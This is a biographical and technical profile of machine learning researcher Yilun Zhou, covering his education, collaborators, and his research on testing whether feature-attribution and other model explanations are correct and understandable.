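# The career and research of Yilun Zhou

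## Education, employers and collaborators

Yilun Zhou is a machine learning researcher who works on ways for people to understand and check AI models. He started out in robotics at Duke University, received his doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, and now works at Salesforce Research, part of the business software company. His main contribution is a series of papers, most of them from 2021 to 2023, on the explanations that researchers compute for a model's predictions. The papers cover which predictions deserve explaining, whether the explanations are accurate, and whether people learn anything general from reading them. More recently he has studied large language models, the kind behind chatbots, including their use in grading other models' answers.

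### Explaining a loan decision

Zhou's doctoral thesis, *Techniques for Interpretability and Transparency of Black-Box Models* (2023), opens with the example of a bank that trains a model on its past lending records and then uses it to decide on new mortgage applications. The training procedure finds a pattern that separates the approved applications from the refused ones, so nobody at the bank writes the rule for approval. In a deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees, that pattern can be too intricate for anyone to follow. Such a model is called a black-box model because people cannot directly see how it reaches a prediction.

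The bank wants its model to weigh an applicant's finances and likelihood of repayment. But African American applicants have historically been less well off on average and have faced discrimination from banks, so race correlates with refusal in the old records. A model that refused every African American applicant, whatever else the application contained, could therefore appear quite accurate on the bank's own data.

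A local explanation, which describes why a model made one particular prediction, could expose the problem by showing why the model refused one applicant. A global explanation tries to cover the model's behaviour on a large set of inputs, or on all of them. Zhou worked mostly on feature attribution, a type of local explanation that scores each part of the input by its importance to the prediction. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, and entries such as income, existing debts and race in a mortgage application. If race receives a high score, the bank should not be using the model.

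One popular way of computing the scores is LIME, a method that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, later one of Zhou's mentors, published with Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin in 2016. To explain a refusal, LIME makes many altered copies of the application, with a higher income in one and a smaller debt in another, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear regression to the results, in which copies close to the real application count for more than distant ones:

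predicted chance of approval ≈ w₀ + w₁ × income + w₂ × debt + …

The coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on are the scores. LIME only needs to run the model, so it works on almost any black-box model.

If the model were a linear formula, such as y = 10x₁ + 5x₂ + 3, many attribution methods would return scores of 10 and 5 for every input, showing that the first feature counts twice as much as the second. In a neural network, a feature's importance can vary between inputs. Income may matter a great deal for one applicant and hardly at all for the next, so a bank that reads three or four explanations cannot be sure how the model treats other applicants.

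Feature attribution also gives the applicant little guidance on what to do next. A counterfactual explanation, another type of local explanation, presents a similar application that the model would have approved, such as one from the same person earning $1,000 more a month. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) examines what happens when people follow such advice only partly and reapply, for instance after raising their monthly income by $800 instead of $1,000.

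### Duke and MIT

According to his CV, Zhou studied at Duke from August 2013 to December 2016 and earned a Bachelor of Science in Engineering. His advisors there were the roboticists George Konidaris and Kris Hauser. They let him lead his own research project in his second year, which he says made him want a research career. He published five papers with one or the other of them, the last in April 2018, when he was already at MIT.

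He entered MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science in September 2017, finished a master's degree in June 2019, and went straight on to a doctorate, which he completed in February 2023. Julie Shah supervised both degrees and co-wrote ten of the twenty papers on his CV.

Shah's department is Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before joining the faculty, she worked at Boeing on robots for aerospace manufacturing, according to MIT Work of the Future, a university initiative on technology and jobs that she helped to lead. Her Interactive Robotics Group, part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), studies robots that work alongside people. Such a robot has to infer what its teammates are thinking and what they prefer, often from unwritten habits, and revise the team's plan quickly when something goes wrong. The group's work has been used in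 assembly lines, healthcare, transportation and defence, according to its page, MIT CSAIL's *Interactive Robotics Group*. Zhou's thesis is about how people can understand a machine, the reverse of the group's usual problem.

Shah's way of supervising did much to let Zhou write an interpretability thesis in a robotics group. In his acknowledgments, Zhou writes that she "constantly encouraged my exploration" while he looked for a topic, and he calls this probably the biggest factor in his becoming an independent researcher. He had spent his master's years on commonsense reasoning. He then worked with Mycal Tucker on how artificial agents learn to communicate and coordinate, and with Vishakha Patil, Ganesh Ghalme and Vineet Nair on fairness in automated decisions, a project that began when he heard Patil present a paper at a conference in early 2020. Neither subject became his thesis, which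 in hindsight he traces to a course project by two labmates in late 2019.

Gallagher's (2024) *Julie Shah named head of the Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics* announced Shah's appointment from 1 May 2024. According to Lila Sciences' profile, *Julie Shah, PhD*, she still holds that post, directs the Interactive Robotics Group, and is Chief Robotics Officer at Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI-run laboratories.

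Besides Shah, the members of the thesis committee were Ribeiro, then at Microsoft Research, and the MIT professors Jacob Andreas, who works on language processing, and Peter Szolovits, who works on AI in medicine. Andreas also advised on a project led by Shawn Im, an undergraduate Zhou was mentoring.

### Internships and talks

Zhou spent three summers of his doctorate in industry. From May to September 2020, he worked with Asish Ghoshal at Facebook AI on active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples people should label next so that a model needs fewer labels. The project had little to do with the rest of the team's work, and Ghoshal left him largely free to define it. It led to a paper the following spring. He was at NVIDIA from May to September 2021, and from May to August 2022 he was at Microsoft Research, where Ribeiro supervised him.

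Between February and June 2022, Zhou gave four talks on model explanations at the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data policy; Meta AI, formerly Facebook AI; an advanced AI class at the University of Michigan; and Brown University. The title of the Meta talk, "The Missing User Manual for Model Interpretability Methods", reflected his complaint that researchers had produced many ways to explain a prediction but little guidance on when to believe those explanations. The same year, the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, recognised him as an outstanding reviewer.

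### Serena Booth and Marco Tulio Ribeiro

Besides Shah, two collaborators did most to shape the thesis. The first, Serena Booth, was a fellow doctoral student in Shah's group who wrote five papers with Zhou between 2020 and 2022. She co-authored three of the five papers behind the thesis's technical chapters, sharing first authorship with Zhou on one of them. They also supervised undergraduates together in the summer of 2020. One of these students, Yiming Zheng, stayed on and later led a paper, published in 2022, that criticised a type of text classifier researchers had taken to be self-explanatory. Zhou wrote that helping Zheng finish it reminded him of his own start at Duke.

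Booth was already interested in misplaced trust when she began the work. For her undergraduate thesis at Harvard, she disguised a robot as a food delivery agent and had it ask students to let it into their dormitories. Individuals were a little suspicious of it, but groups readily let it in, she told Brown CS News (*Serena Booth Joins Brown CS As Assistant Professor*, 2024). In her doctoral research, she found that even experts make systematic errors when writing reward functions, the formulas that define success for a learning system. Her research is closely related to Zhou's because she studies how people tell a system what to do and how they judge whether it has learned it.

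Serena Booth finished her doctorate in 2023, the same year as Zhou. From 2023 to 2025 she worked on AI policy for the US Senate's Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs Committee, according to her biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Serena Booth*. She is now an assistant professor of computer science at Brown, and her faculty page, Brown CS's *Serena Booth*, lists her as teaching a course on human-AI interaction in autumn 2026.

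Ribeiro was the more senior of the two. He had developed LIME as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and at Microsoft Research he continued to study how people interpret, test and debug models. Zhou and Booth brought him into a project after the summer of 2020, and by the time of the thesis he had mentored Zhou for three years. Zhou says that Ribeiro's taste in research strongly influenced his choice of projects and pushed him towards more ambitious ones. He also thanks Ribeiro for help with speaking and writing. One lasting result is Zhou's habit of putting an overview figure on the first page of every paper.

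Zhou and Ribeiro published two papers together, both in 2022, one on whether feature attributions are correct and one on whether people can understand a model from its local explanations. The second examines LIME, which Ribeiro co-invented, among other methods, and shows how easily its users over-generalise from a handful of explanations. Ribeiro's involvement makes it hard to dismiss this criticism as an outsider's misunderstanding. His personal page, whose list of publications stops in 2023, describes him as a researcher at Google DeepMind and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington.

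### Amazon and Salesforce

Zhou started at Amazon as an applied scientist in January 2023, the month he submitted his thesis, and then moved to Salesforce. His Salesforce author page, *Yilun Zhou*, gives his title as Senior Research Scientist and his long-term aim as trustworthy and responsible machine learning. It lists his recent subjects as the interpretability, reasoning and social effects of large language models.

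The date of Zhou's move from Amazon is not public. His CV, whose newest entry is a paper from August 2023, still lists Amazon as his current employer. *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024), which introduced a collection of competition mathematics problems for testing language models, gives his affiliation in January 2024 as MIT. This is weak evidence of where he was working, because the paper on counterfactual explanations also lists him at MIT in August 2023, seven months after he started at Amazon. He evidently kept using the university affiliation after leaving MIT. By 2025 he was publishing with Caiming Xiong and Shafiq Joty, both of Salesforce. He most likely changed jobs between mid-2023 and 2025.

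His co-authors changed when he changed employers. The ACL Anthology, the main public archive of research on language technology, has an author page for *Yilun Zhou*. It is more reliable than most databases, some of which merge his work with that of other researchers who share his name. The last paper it lists with Shah is from 2023. Since 2025, his most frequent co-authors there have been Joty and Austin Xu, with three papers each, mostly on using language models as graders. He has continued to work with Daking Rai and Ziyu Yao through the change, publishing with them in 2023 on translating questions into database queries and in 2025 on how language models do arithmetic internally. The archive lists four of his papers from 2026, on subjects including how well models debug code and how AI agents persuade one another.

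## From robotics to explaining models

### Robots and common sense

The five papers that Zhou wrote with his Duke advisors were about robotics. According to his CV, the two with George Konidaris deal with how a robot can represent and learn the ways objects affect one another. The three with Kris Hauser cover motion planning, neural networks for robotic tasks, and grasp planning, which means choosing the position and angle of a robot's hand before it closes on an object. For the 2017 grasping paper, Zhou and Hauser used a neural network to score possible grasps and searched for one with a high score. Zhou's thesis work similarly searches for inputs that make a trained network produce a chosen output.

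At MIT he began working on common-sense knowledge with Steven Schockaert of Cardiff University, still partly motivated by household robots. A robot told to "wash the plates" has to work out that a dishwasher would help. ConceptNet, a public database that joins nearly a million words and phrases by labelled links, can supply some of this knowledge. Chains of links can connect two words that have no direct link, but many chains are nonsense. One standard method connected "lead" to "poison" by way of "take" and "give", because it treated "lead" as a verb instead of the metal.

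Zhou, Schockaert and Shah (2019), in *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness*, asked people online which of two chains of linked concepts seemed more natural. They collected about 90,000 pairs and trained a network to score each chain. If two chains score m₁ and m₂, the network predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂). The network's best chain from "lead" to "poison" ran through "toxic" and "lethal". On common English words, the best version of the network matched people's choices 67.9% of the time, against 57.5% for the best of the simpler methods. No model could match every choice, because people disagree with one another. On a separate set of questions, each answered by 16 people, a model that always sided with the majority would have matched only 70.1% of the answers.

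A second paper, Zhou, Shah and Schockaert (2019), *Learning Household Task Knowledge from WikiHow Descriptions*, used 12,431 sets of instructions from the how-to website to train a network. The network was 91.1% accurate at identifying whether a step belonged to a task, but only 75.2% accurate at identifying which of two steps came first. Some of the ordering errors hardly matter, since many household steps can be done in either order.

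Zhou did not study how the network reached its answers in either project, or in his later work with Mycal Tucker on multi-agent communication, which he calls "transitional" in his acknowledgments.

### The course project

Serena Booth and her labmate Ankit Shah invited Zhou to join the course project that led to his thesis. They wanted to find images for which a classifier gives a chosen output, such as a 50% probability for each of two classes. Altering the pixels of any image until the output fits usually produces an image that the classifier would never be given in use. In *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks*, Booth, Shah and colleagues (2020) looked for plausible images that gave the right output.

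They began with a simple artificial dataset in which every picture showed a triangle on top of a rectangle. The picture was a house if the rectangle was wide and a rocket if it was slim. Their program drew each picture from three measurements, so they knew exactly how likely any picture was. They then searched for pictures that a 97.3%-accurate classifier rated about equally likely to be either, and its output on the pictures they found averaged 51.0%. Some of these pictures had proportions halfway between a house and a rocket, while others had extreme shapes, such as very low rectangles.

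They had more difficulty with handwritten digits. They had no exact formula for how likely a digit image was, so they trained two generators, networks that turn a short list of random numbers into an image. With the generator that made sharper images, the search returned fewer than ten distinct examples for each target. They suspected that the classifier was overconfident on realistic digits, but they had not tested this.

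### How Bayes-TrEx works

The follow-up, *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), turned the project into a general method. "TrEx" stands for transparency by example, which means studying a model by finding inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Researchers usually compute explanations for inputs from the test set, the data they held back from training. A very accurate model makes few confident mistakes there, so researchers may have almost no examples of such mistakes to study.

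The user first writes the behaviour as a function of the input and the model's prediction, and sets a target value. Suppose a classifier separates photographs of corgis from those of bread. The function for finding ambivalent predictions is the difference between the two class probabilities, and the target is 0. The function for finding confident mistakes is the probability of the predicted class if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the target is 1.

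The method then scores each input x by two things: how plausible it is, and how close its behaviour b(x) comes to the target b*. In Bayesian statistics these play the parts of the prior and the likelihood, and their product is proportional to the posterior, the distribution from which the method draws its examples:

posterior(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−(b(x) − b*)² / 2σ²)

Here p(x) is the plausibility of the input, and σ sets the tolerance around the target. The search would fail without this tolerance because hardly any image gives a difference of exactly 0, and rewarding only exact matches would not guide the search toward them. Zhou and his co-authors used σ = 0.05 in all their image experiments.

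Take two photographs. The classifier gives the first a 55% chance of being a corgi and a 45% chance of being bread, a difference of 0.10. It gives the second 51% and 49%, a difference of 0.02. The likelihood terms are:

- first photograph: exp(−0.10² / 0.005) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14
- second photograph: exp(−0.02² / 0.005) = exp(−0.08) ≈ 0.92

If the photographs are equally plausible, the method favours the second by a factor of about 6.8. If the first is ten times as plausible, the method favours the first by a factor of about 1.5. A photograph with a 90–10 split has a likelihood term of about 10⁻⁵⁶, which is too small for any realistic plausibility to offset.

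With ten classes, a difference of 0 between the probabilities of, say, 1 and 7 is not enough, because an image to which the classifier gives a 10% chance of being each digit also meets that condition. The method therefore multiplies in a second Gaussian term, based on the smaller of the two chosen probabilities minus the largest of the others. The target for this difference is 0.5, which an image can reach only if the two chosen classes each have a probability of 50%.

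Examples come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution by taking a long walk through it. The simplest version starts at some input and proposes a small random change. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior, and it accepts one that lowers the posterior with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. A step from the second photograph to an equally plausible one like the first would be accepted about 15% of the time. For digits and clothes, the walk was through the five random numbers that the generator takes as input, using a more efficient variant guided by the classifier's gradients.

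### What the image searches found

Booth and colleagues tried the method on images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags) and CLEVR (computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders). MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have ten classes, which make 45 possible pairs. The search found ambivalent images for 38 of the digit pairs and 28 of the clothing pairs. The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test sets, with 10,000 images each, had ambivalent images for only 10 and 12 pairs, respectively.

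That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is. The ambivalent images came from the blurrier of the two generators, and a 50–50 prediction may be right for a blurred digit. With the sharper generator, the search mostly failed, as it had in the course project. Either the sampler could not work with that generator, or there were almost no ambivalent images to find. To find out which, the team trained a second classifier to split its prediction evenly between each digit and the next, so that it would classify a clear 0 as half 0 and half 1. With this classifier and the same generator, the search succeeded for all ten pairs, and the team concluded that the original classifier rarely gives ambivalent predictions on sharp, realistic digits.

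This was a good check, and many papers would have left the failure unexplained, but it does not quite settle the matter. With the second classifier, every ordinary 0 was a correct answer to the search for images between 0 and 1, so correct answers were easy for the sampler to find. With the first classifier, it might still have missed a few ambivalent images among thousands of clear ones.

To look for confident mistakes, the team left a class out of the scene generator. If the generator produced no spheres, for example, any scene in which the classifier confidently detected one had to be an error. The classifier gave one scene of cubes and cylinders a 97.1% probability of containing exactly one sphere. The team then computed a saliency map, a feature attribution shown as an image of the pixels that mattered, and it highlighted a small red cylinder. Removing the cylinder cut the probability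 to 0.1%. This result is stronger evidence than the map, since saliency maps can be wrong, as Zhou's next papers showed.

The test sets were a poor source of such mistakes. The digit classifier got 84 test images wrong with at least 85% confidence, but when the researchers checked them by hand, 60 turned out to be mislabeled. In the 15,000 CLEVR test images, the classifier never confidently predicted two cylinders by mistake. Bayes-TrEx produced some images that caused this mistake, including one at 90.2% confidence, but it did not do so reliably. Zhou reports an average confidence of only 54.5% across the samples for that target.

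The most practical result concerned ADDA, a technique for adapting a classifier to a new kind of image without new labels. The researchers trained one classifier on photographs of house numbers and used ADDA to train another on the same photographs plus unlabelled MNIST digits. ADDA raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%. The team then generated images that each classifier labelled with high confidence, and checked 100 per classifier by hand, ten for each digit it predicted. The ADDA classifier was right on 72% of its images and the unadapted one on 80%. All ten images that the ADDA classifier labelled as 1 were 0s. The gap between the classifiers is only eight images, mostly due to the digit 1, so it is weak evidence that ADDA makes classifiers overconfident. However, the confusion of 0 with 1 is a specific fault that the overall accuracy did not show.

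### RoCUS and the arm that got stuck

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020) took the method back to robotics in *RoCUS*. Nadia Figueroa, then a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, joined them. A controller is the program that determines how a robot moves, and its designers usually optimise a few things, such as reaching the target quickly. Other behaviour, such as how close the robot passes to obstacles, emerges without anyone specifying it. *RoCUS* searches for situations that bring out a behaviour of either kind.

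Plausibility matters here too. Zhou gives the example of a self-driving car that will operate only in New York City. Its engineers would learn little from the fact that it swerves violently for a farm animal at 60 miles per hour, and would rather know that it swerves a little, at lower speed, when a pedestrian steps towards it. In RoCUS the prior is therefore the distribution of situations that the robot will face, and the behaviour is a function of the situation and the robot's path through it.

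Robots required two changes to the mathematics. First, a path's length, unlike a probability, has no upper limit, so there may be no natural target for "as long as possible". RoCUS rescales such a behaviour by its average and spread, maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and aims for 1. Second, the user picks α rather than σ. α is roughly the share of ordinary runs that should count as close enough to the target, and RoCUS calculates σ from it.

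The team studied two simulated tasks with three controllers each. In one, a point-sized robot crossed an arena full of obstacles. In the other, an arm with seven joints reached under a T-shaped divider on a table to a target on the left or the right. Both tasks used a planner that grows a tree of random movements until a branch reaches the target, and a "dynamical system" that heads straight for the target and uses a formula to bend its motion around obstacles. The third controller was a neural network, which learned from example paths in the arena task and by trial and error in the arm task.

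In the arena, the researchers looked for obstacle layouts that let the robot travel in nearly a straight line. In most of the samples for the network trained on examples, the robot passed the obstacles on the left, and repeated searches gave the same result. Nothing in the network's design favoured a side, so Zhou attributes the bias to chance in the training data or the training itself. The network also steered very close to obstacles, because a smoothing step used to prepare the example paths had pulled them tight around every corner.

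On the arm, the dynamical system reached its target in fewer than 15% of runs, although it always succeeded when the simulation moved the hand alone. The team sampled the targets for which the hand finished closest to where it should be, and all the successful runs were on the left. This suggested that the forearm and elbow might be catching on the divider's edge, because the formula kept only the hand clear of it. The arm's build made this more likely on the right. The researchers widened the safety margin around the divider's edges from 10 to 20 centimetres, which pushed the whole arm further out. The successful targets then lay on both sides, and Zhou describes the improvement as drastic.

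This is the clearest case in either paper of the method leading to a repair, although a simpler test might have led to the same one. Roughly one run in seven succeeded, so a few hundred random trials would probably have shown that the successes were all on one side. The team compared RoCUS with the simpler approach of running many random situations and keeping the most extreme, but on a different task, the arena task. RoCUS returned a more varied set of situations than the simpler approach, whose extreme cases tended to resemble one another.

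### Generators and small test domains

Both methods need a source of realistic inputs. The robot tasks had simulators, and CLEVR scenes come from a graphics program, but for medical scans someone would first have to train a good generator. Generators tend to miss some of the variety in real data and take a lot of computation to train for large images. Booth and colleagues also say that sampling through a generator with many input numbers is an open problem, which limited Bayes-TrEx to generators with few. Their images of digits and clothes were only 28 pixels square. The experiments show that the idea works at that scale, but not whether it would work on the models that people most need to check.

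The same authors also warn that finding no bad examples in a search does not prove a model sound, and might lead users to trust it too much. They had no way to estimate how much of the relevant behaviour their samples covered.

The user also has to decide in advance which behaviour to search for. The bank in Zhou's mortgage example might never think to search for decisions that depend on race. It could instead search for confident refusals and compute their feature attributions, but that would expose the problem only if the attributions were accurate.

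## Testing whether explanations are correct and understandable

### A circular check

Zhou uses an X-ray example to explain why the accuracy of explanations matters. A model learns to detect cancer from scans taken at a general hospital and a specialist cancer centre, which prints a timestamp in the top-left corner of its images. Many more of the centre's scans show cancer, so the model can do well by detecting the timestamp. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label without being a reason for it, and the model would miss cancers in scans from anywhere else. Its developers might compute a saliency map to rule this out. If the map highlights the tumour, they will probably trust the model, even if the map is wrong.

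People cannot compare an explanation map with the model's actual reasoning, because they would not need the map if they knew that reasoning. Zhou called this circular logic in the 2022 MIT News explainer *How to tell if artificial intelligence is working the way we want*.

Researchers had mostly tested explanations indirectly. Some checked whether explanations agreed with human judgement, but a model can reach the same answer as a doctor in a way no doctor would. Others deleted the features with the highest scores and measured how much the prediction changed. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that this second test fails when either of two features is enough for the prediction, because deleting only one changes nothing and makes that feature look useless.

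### Planting a watermark

They instead trained models whose reasoning they already knew. They first randomized the labels of a set of images, keeping each label with probability r and otherwise switching it to the opposite one. A model using only the original image content could then have an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5, the labels are completely random and this limit is 50%. The team then altered the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image now labelled positive, and trained a new model on the altered images.

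If that model is 95% accurate on new images, it must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the images carries information about the label. Luck could not plausibly explain that accuracy, since the chance of guessing at least 190 of 200 coin flips correctly is below one in 10⁴³.

Earlier tests of this kind had not changed the labels. In 2020 Julius Adebayo and others placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and assumed that a correct map would highlight only the background. Zhou and his co-authors trained a model on the same data and found that it could also classify the images from the animals alone. Nobody could therefore tell which maps were wrong without knowing which part of the image the model was using.

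To score a map, the team computed its attribution percentage, the share of the total importance that falls inside the planted region F:

Attr%(F) = Σ |sᵢ| over the pixels in F ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. F includes everywhere the watermark might appear. It is the same for both classes because a model can also use the watermark's absence to classify an image as negative.

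If the region covers 40% of the image, a random map would score about 40% and a correct one close to 100%. The best method the team tested was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect on the prediction across many combinations of the other features. It averaged 69% at that region size, slightly less than halfway between the random and correct scores.

### Results on birds and beer reviews

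For the main image experiment, the team collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species from Flickr and trained 100 models to tell similar species apart. For each model, the team planted one of five alterations in the images: blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour, a stripe of random noise, or a watermark. The team used only the 70 models that passed 95% accuracy to compare SHAP, LIME and three methods based on the network's internal gradients or activations.

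None of the five consistently scored near 100%, and their scores depended heavily on the alteration. The maps were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that its absence had led to a negative prediction. In a separate experiment, SHAP gave more weight to watermarks in larger type, although developers most need help finding the marks they would otherwise overlook.

The measure is strict because it adds up every pixel. Faint speckle over the rest of the image lowers the score even if a person would spot the watermark at once, so a score of 69% does not measure how often a developer would miss the problem. The variation between alterations is more worrying, because a developer looking for an unknown flaw cannot know which method suits it.

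For text, Zhou and colleagues used 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They first tested attention, a component that gives each word a weight before the network combines the words. Many researchers had read these weights as importance scores. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have been relying on the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, while making up 7.9% of the words.

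The team then made the articles informative in only one half of each review. One model put its attention exclusively on the informative articles, but the pattern did not persist when they trained the model ten more times. This may be partly because the network reads the whole review in both directions before it assigns the attention weights, so information about an article can reach the representations of other words. In that case, the weights could be low on words that matter a lot, which is a good reason not to treat them as explanations.

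Rationale models did better. In these models, one network selects a few words, called the rationale, and another classifies the text from those words alone. They selected the articles almost perfectly in the first test. But when only half of the articles were informative, a version trained by reinforcement learning missed some of the informative ones and selected some of the useless ones. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, Yiming Zheng's paper on these models, proposed a separate evaluation for them. Zhou's thesis cites this work as a rare earlier study of whether people can understand explanations.

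The practical advice from these experiments is that developers should do a "dry run" before explaining a real model. They first train another model that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then check that their chosen explanation method finds it.

### Are planted features realistic?

A watermark on a bird photograph may poorly represent the shortcuts that models learn from real data. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) concede that such tests cover only the kinds of reasoning that researchers can induce. The earlier paper had suggested using image and text generators to plant more natural features.

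Real shortcuts also tend to exist alongside genuine evidence, which the main experiment removed entirely. The team addressed this in part by training 120 more models on labels that kept between none and all of their original meaning. They used Shapley values, the theory behind SHAP, to calculate how much importance the planted region should receive. For a near-perfect model at r = 0.7, it should receive at least 80% of the total. Many maps fell outside the calculated range, including some from SHAP itself. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because the calculation divides up a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, while SHAP explains single predictions.

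The objection matters more when a method passes the test than when it fails. A method that finds a planted watermark may still miss a subtler pattern in real scans. But there is little reason to expect a method to do better on harder cases if it misses a feature that the model depends on completely.

### Optimising the score directly

Most researchers do not plant features. They judge explanations by proxy metrics, indirect scores that they use because the model's true reasoning is unknown. One of the most popular is comprehensiveness, which measures how quickly the prediction changes as someone deletes words in order of their supposed importance:

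κ(x, e) = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its l top-ranked words)], for l = 0 to L

Here f is the model's output, L is the number of words in the text x, and e is the explanation that ranks those words. A higher score is better.

Suppose a classifier gives "a great film" a 0.9 probability of being positive, and this drops to 0.5 when "great" is removed. If an explanation ranks "great" first, removing zero, one, two and three words in ranked order lowers the probability by 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, for an average score of 0.3. If it ranks "great" last, the drops are 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, for a score of 0.1.

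An explanation method has all the information it needs to compute the formula. Zhou and Shah therefore asked why anyone should design a method on other grounds and then test it on this metric, when a program could search for the ranking with the best score. They call a metric "solvable" if such a search is possible. The movie-review sentences in their experiment averaged 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10¹⁷ ways. That is too many to try, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time. At each step, the program extends each partial ranking with every remaining word and keeps the 100 best results.

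The search maximised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Sufficiency is a companion metric that adds words back in order of importance and is better when the prediction returns quickly to its original value. The search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME and 0.612 for SHAP, and took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. A version that kept only one option at each step still scored 0.717, in 0.38 seconds.

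The search may be subject to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah checked the search's explanations on four other metrics and found them competitive on three. On the fourth, random rankings beat every real method, and they argue that the metric is flawed. The search's advantage also did not collapse when they added noise to the rankings, though it might have if the program had merely found odd word combinations that confuse the model.

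They also planted short phrases such as "Not worth the money!" in reviews with random labels and retrained the model. The table shows each method's comprehensiveness on the original model alongside its precision in two of these tests. Precision is the share of planted words that the method ranked at the top.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Precision, phrases in one class | Precision, phrases in both classes |
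|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 92% | 67% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 84% | 72% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 75% | 61% |
| Plain gradient | 0.327 | 77% | 70% |
| Random | 0.218 | 24% | 25% |

The plain gradient method, which measures how sharply the output responds to tiny changes in each word, scored less than half as high as beam search on comprehensiveness, but it did slightly better when both classes contained planted phrases. A high comprehensiveness score means that deleting words in the given order changes the output quickly, but it is not a reliable sign that the explanation has found what the model uses.

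The metric may also be unreliable because the deletions leave fragments such as "The is". These are unlike anything in the training data, so a model's output on them may reveal little about how it processes a normal sentence.

Zhou and Shah still recommend their program to practitioners, which is reasonable for anyone who already accepts these metrics, though it only ranks words and doesn't measure how much more important one is than the next. Their more radical advice to researchers is that a good score is weak support for a new method if anyone can get a near-optimal one by searching for it. The method's inventors should instead show "demonstrable utility", a measurable improvement in some task that people care about.

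### Correct explanations that nobody can use

An explanation can be entirely correct and still be no help. Zhou's example is a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of bits that people use to check whether anyone has tampered with the file. For a one-megabyte file, a program could work out whether flipping each of the roughly 8.4 million bits would change each bit of a 128-bit hash. Every answer would be right, but a reader still wouldn't know what kinds of file produce what kinds of hash, because cryptographers design these functions to prevent that. Linear regression is at the other extreme, since its explanation scores are the same for every input.

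Zhou places neural networks somewhere between the two. He uses "understandability" to mean how well people can infer a model's general behaviour from its local explanations, and treats it as separate from correctness. For example, an explanation that gave every bit of the file a score of zero would be very easy to understand but completely wrong.

*ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022), short for "explanation summary", proposed a way to measure this. Someone who has read a few explanations writes what they think they have learned as a precise rule, and a program checks the rule against explanations for a whole dataset.

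Their main test case was a classifier of movie reviews, explained with SHAP scores scaled to lie between −1 and 1. One rule covers negation words such as "not", "no" and "nothing". It predicts that their scores will be between −1 and 0.002, or in plain terms that they push the prediction towards "negative" or hardly affect it. The program reports three numbers for the rule:

- **Coverage, 1.2%.** This is the share of all words to which the rule applies.
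- **Validity, 89.5%.** This is the share of those words whose scores really are in the predicted range.
- **Sharpness, 65.1%.** This is the chance that the score of a word picked at random from the whole dataset would fall outside the range.

Validity means little without sharpness, because a rule that allowed any score would always be valid. About 35% of random words would satisfy the negation rule by chance, compared with 89.5% of negation words, so the rule captures something about the model. The team had aimed for 90% validity, but exceeding that would have meant raising the upper limit to 0.1, which would have reduced sharpness to 11%. They left the rule unchanged.

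Hasty generalisations are much less reliable. A reader who saw that the word "memorable" had a score of 0.48 in one review might expect words at least as positive to score at least as high, but they did so only 3.1% of the time. To make the rule about 90% valid, the team had to lower the minimum score to −0.01, at which point the rule meant little more than that very positive words rarely count against a review.

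Their full set of nine rules covered every word and was 89.4% valid on reviews they had not used to write it, but its sharpness was only 26.2%, meaning that random words would have satisfied it about 74% of the time. Zhou describes this as a crude understanding that misses many subtleties. Surprisingly, more than a third of common words such as "the" and "of" had non-negligible scores, and the model responded more consistently to negative words than to positive ones. In Zewe's *Unpacking black-box models* (2022), Zhou guessed that reviewers may be politer when they criticise a film.

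ExSum is a stricter way to read explanations than glancing at a handful of them, but its name for what it measures is too strong. The experiments tested the written rules without testing readers, so they do not show that anyone given these nine rules would predict the model's behaviour better. The rules also describe SHAP's scores, so a rule can be valid even if the scores it describes are wrong. Zewe reports that writing rules can take hours of human work, which Zhou hoped AI assistance would shorten.

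### What explanations are for

In his thesis statement, Zhou calls local explanations "promising, but currently insufficient" for understanding a model as a whole. He made this judgement in early 2023, based mainly on classifiers of images and short texts. He told MIT News that people reading the explanations tend to think of models as human-like decision-makers and to over-generalise, and that "we need to calm people down and hold them back".

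Part of the problem is the format, because one score per feature cannot show that a prediction needs at least one of two words. Zhou suggests grouping many counterfactual explanations instead, which could show readers that changing either word alone makes no difference but changing both changes the prediction.

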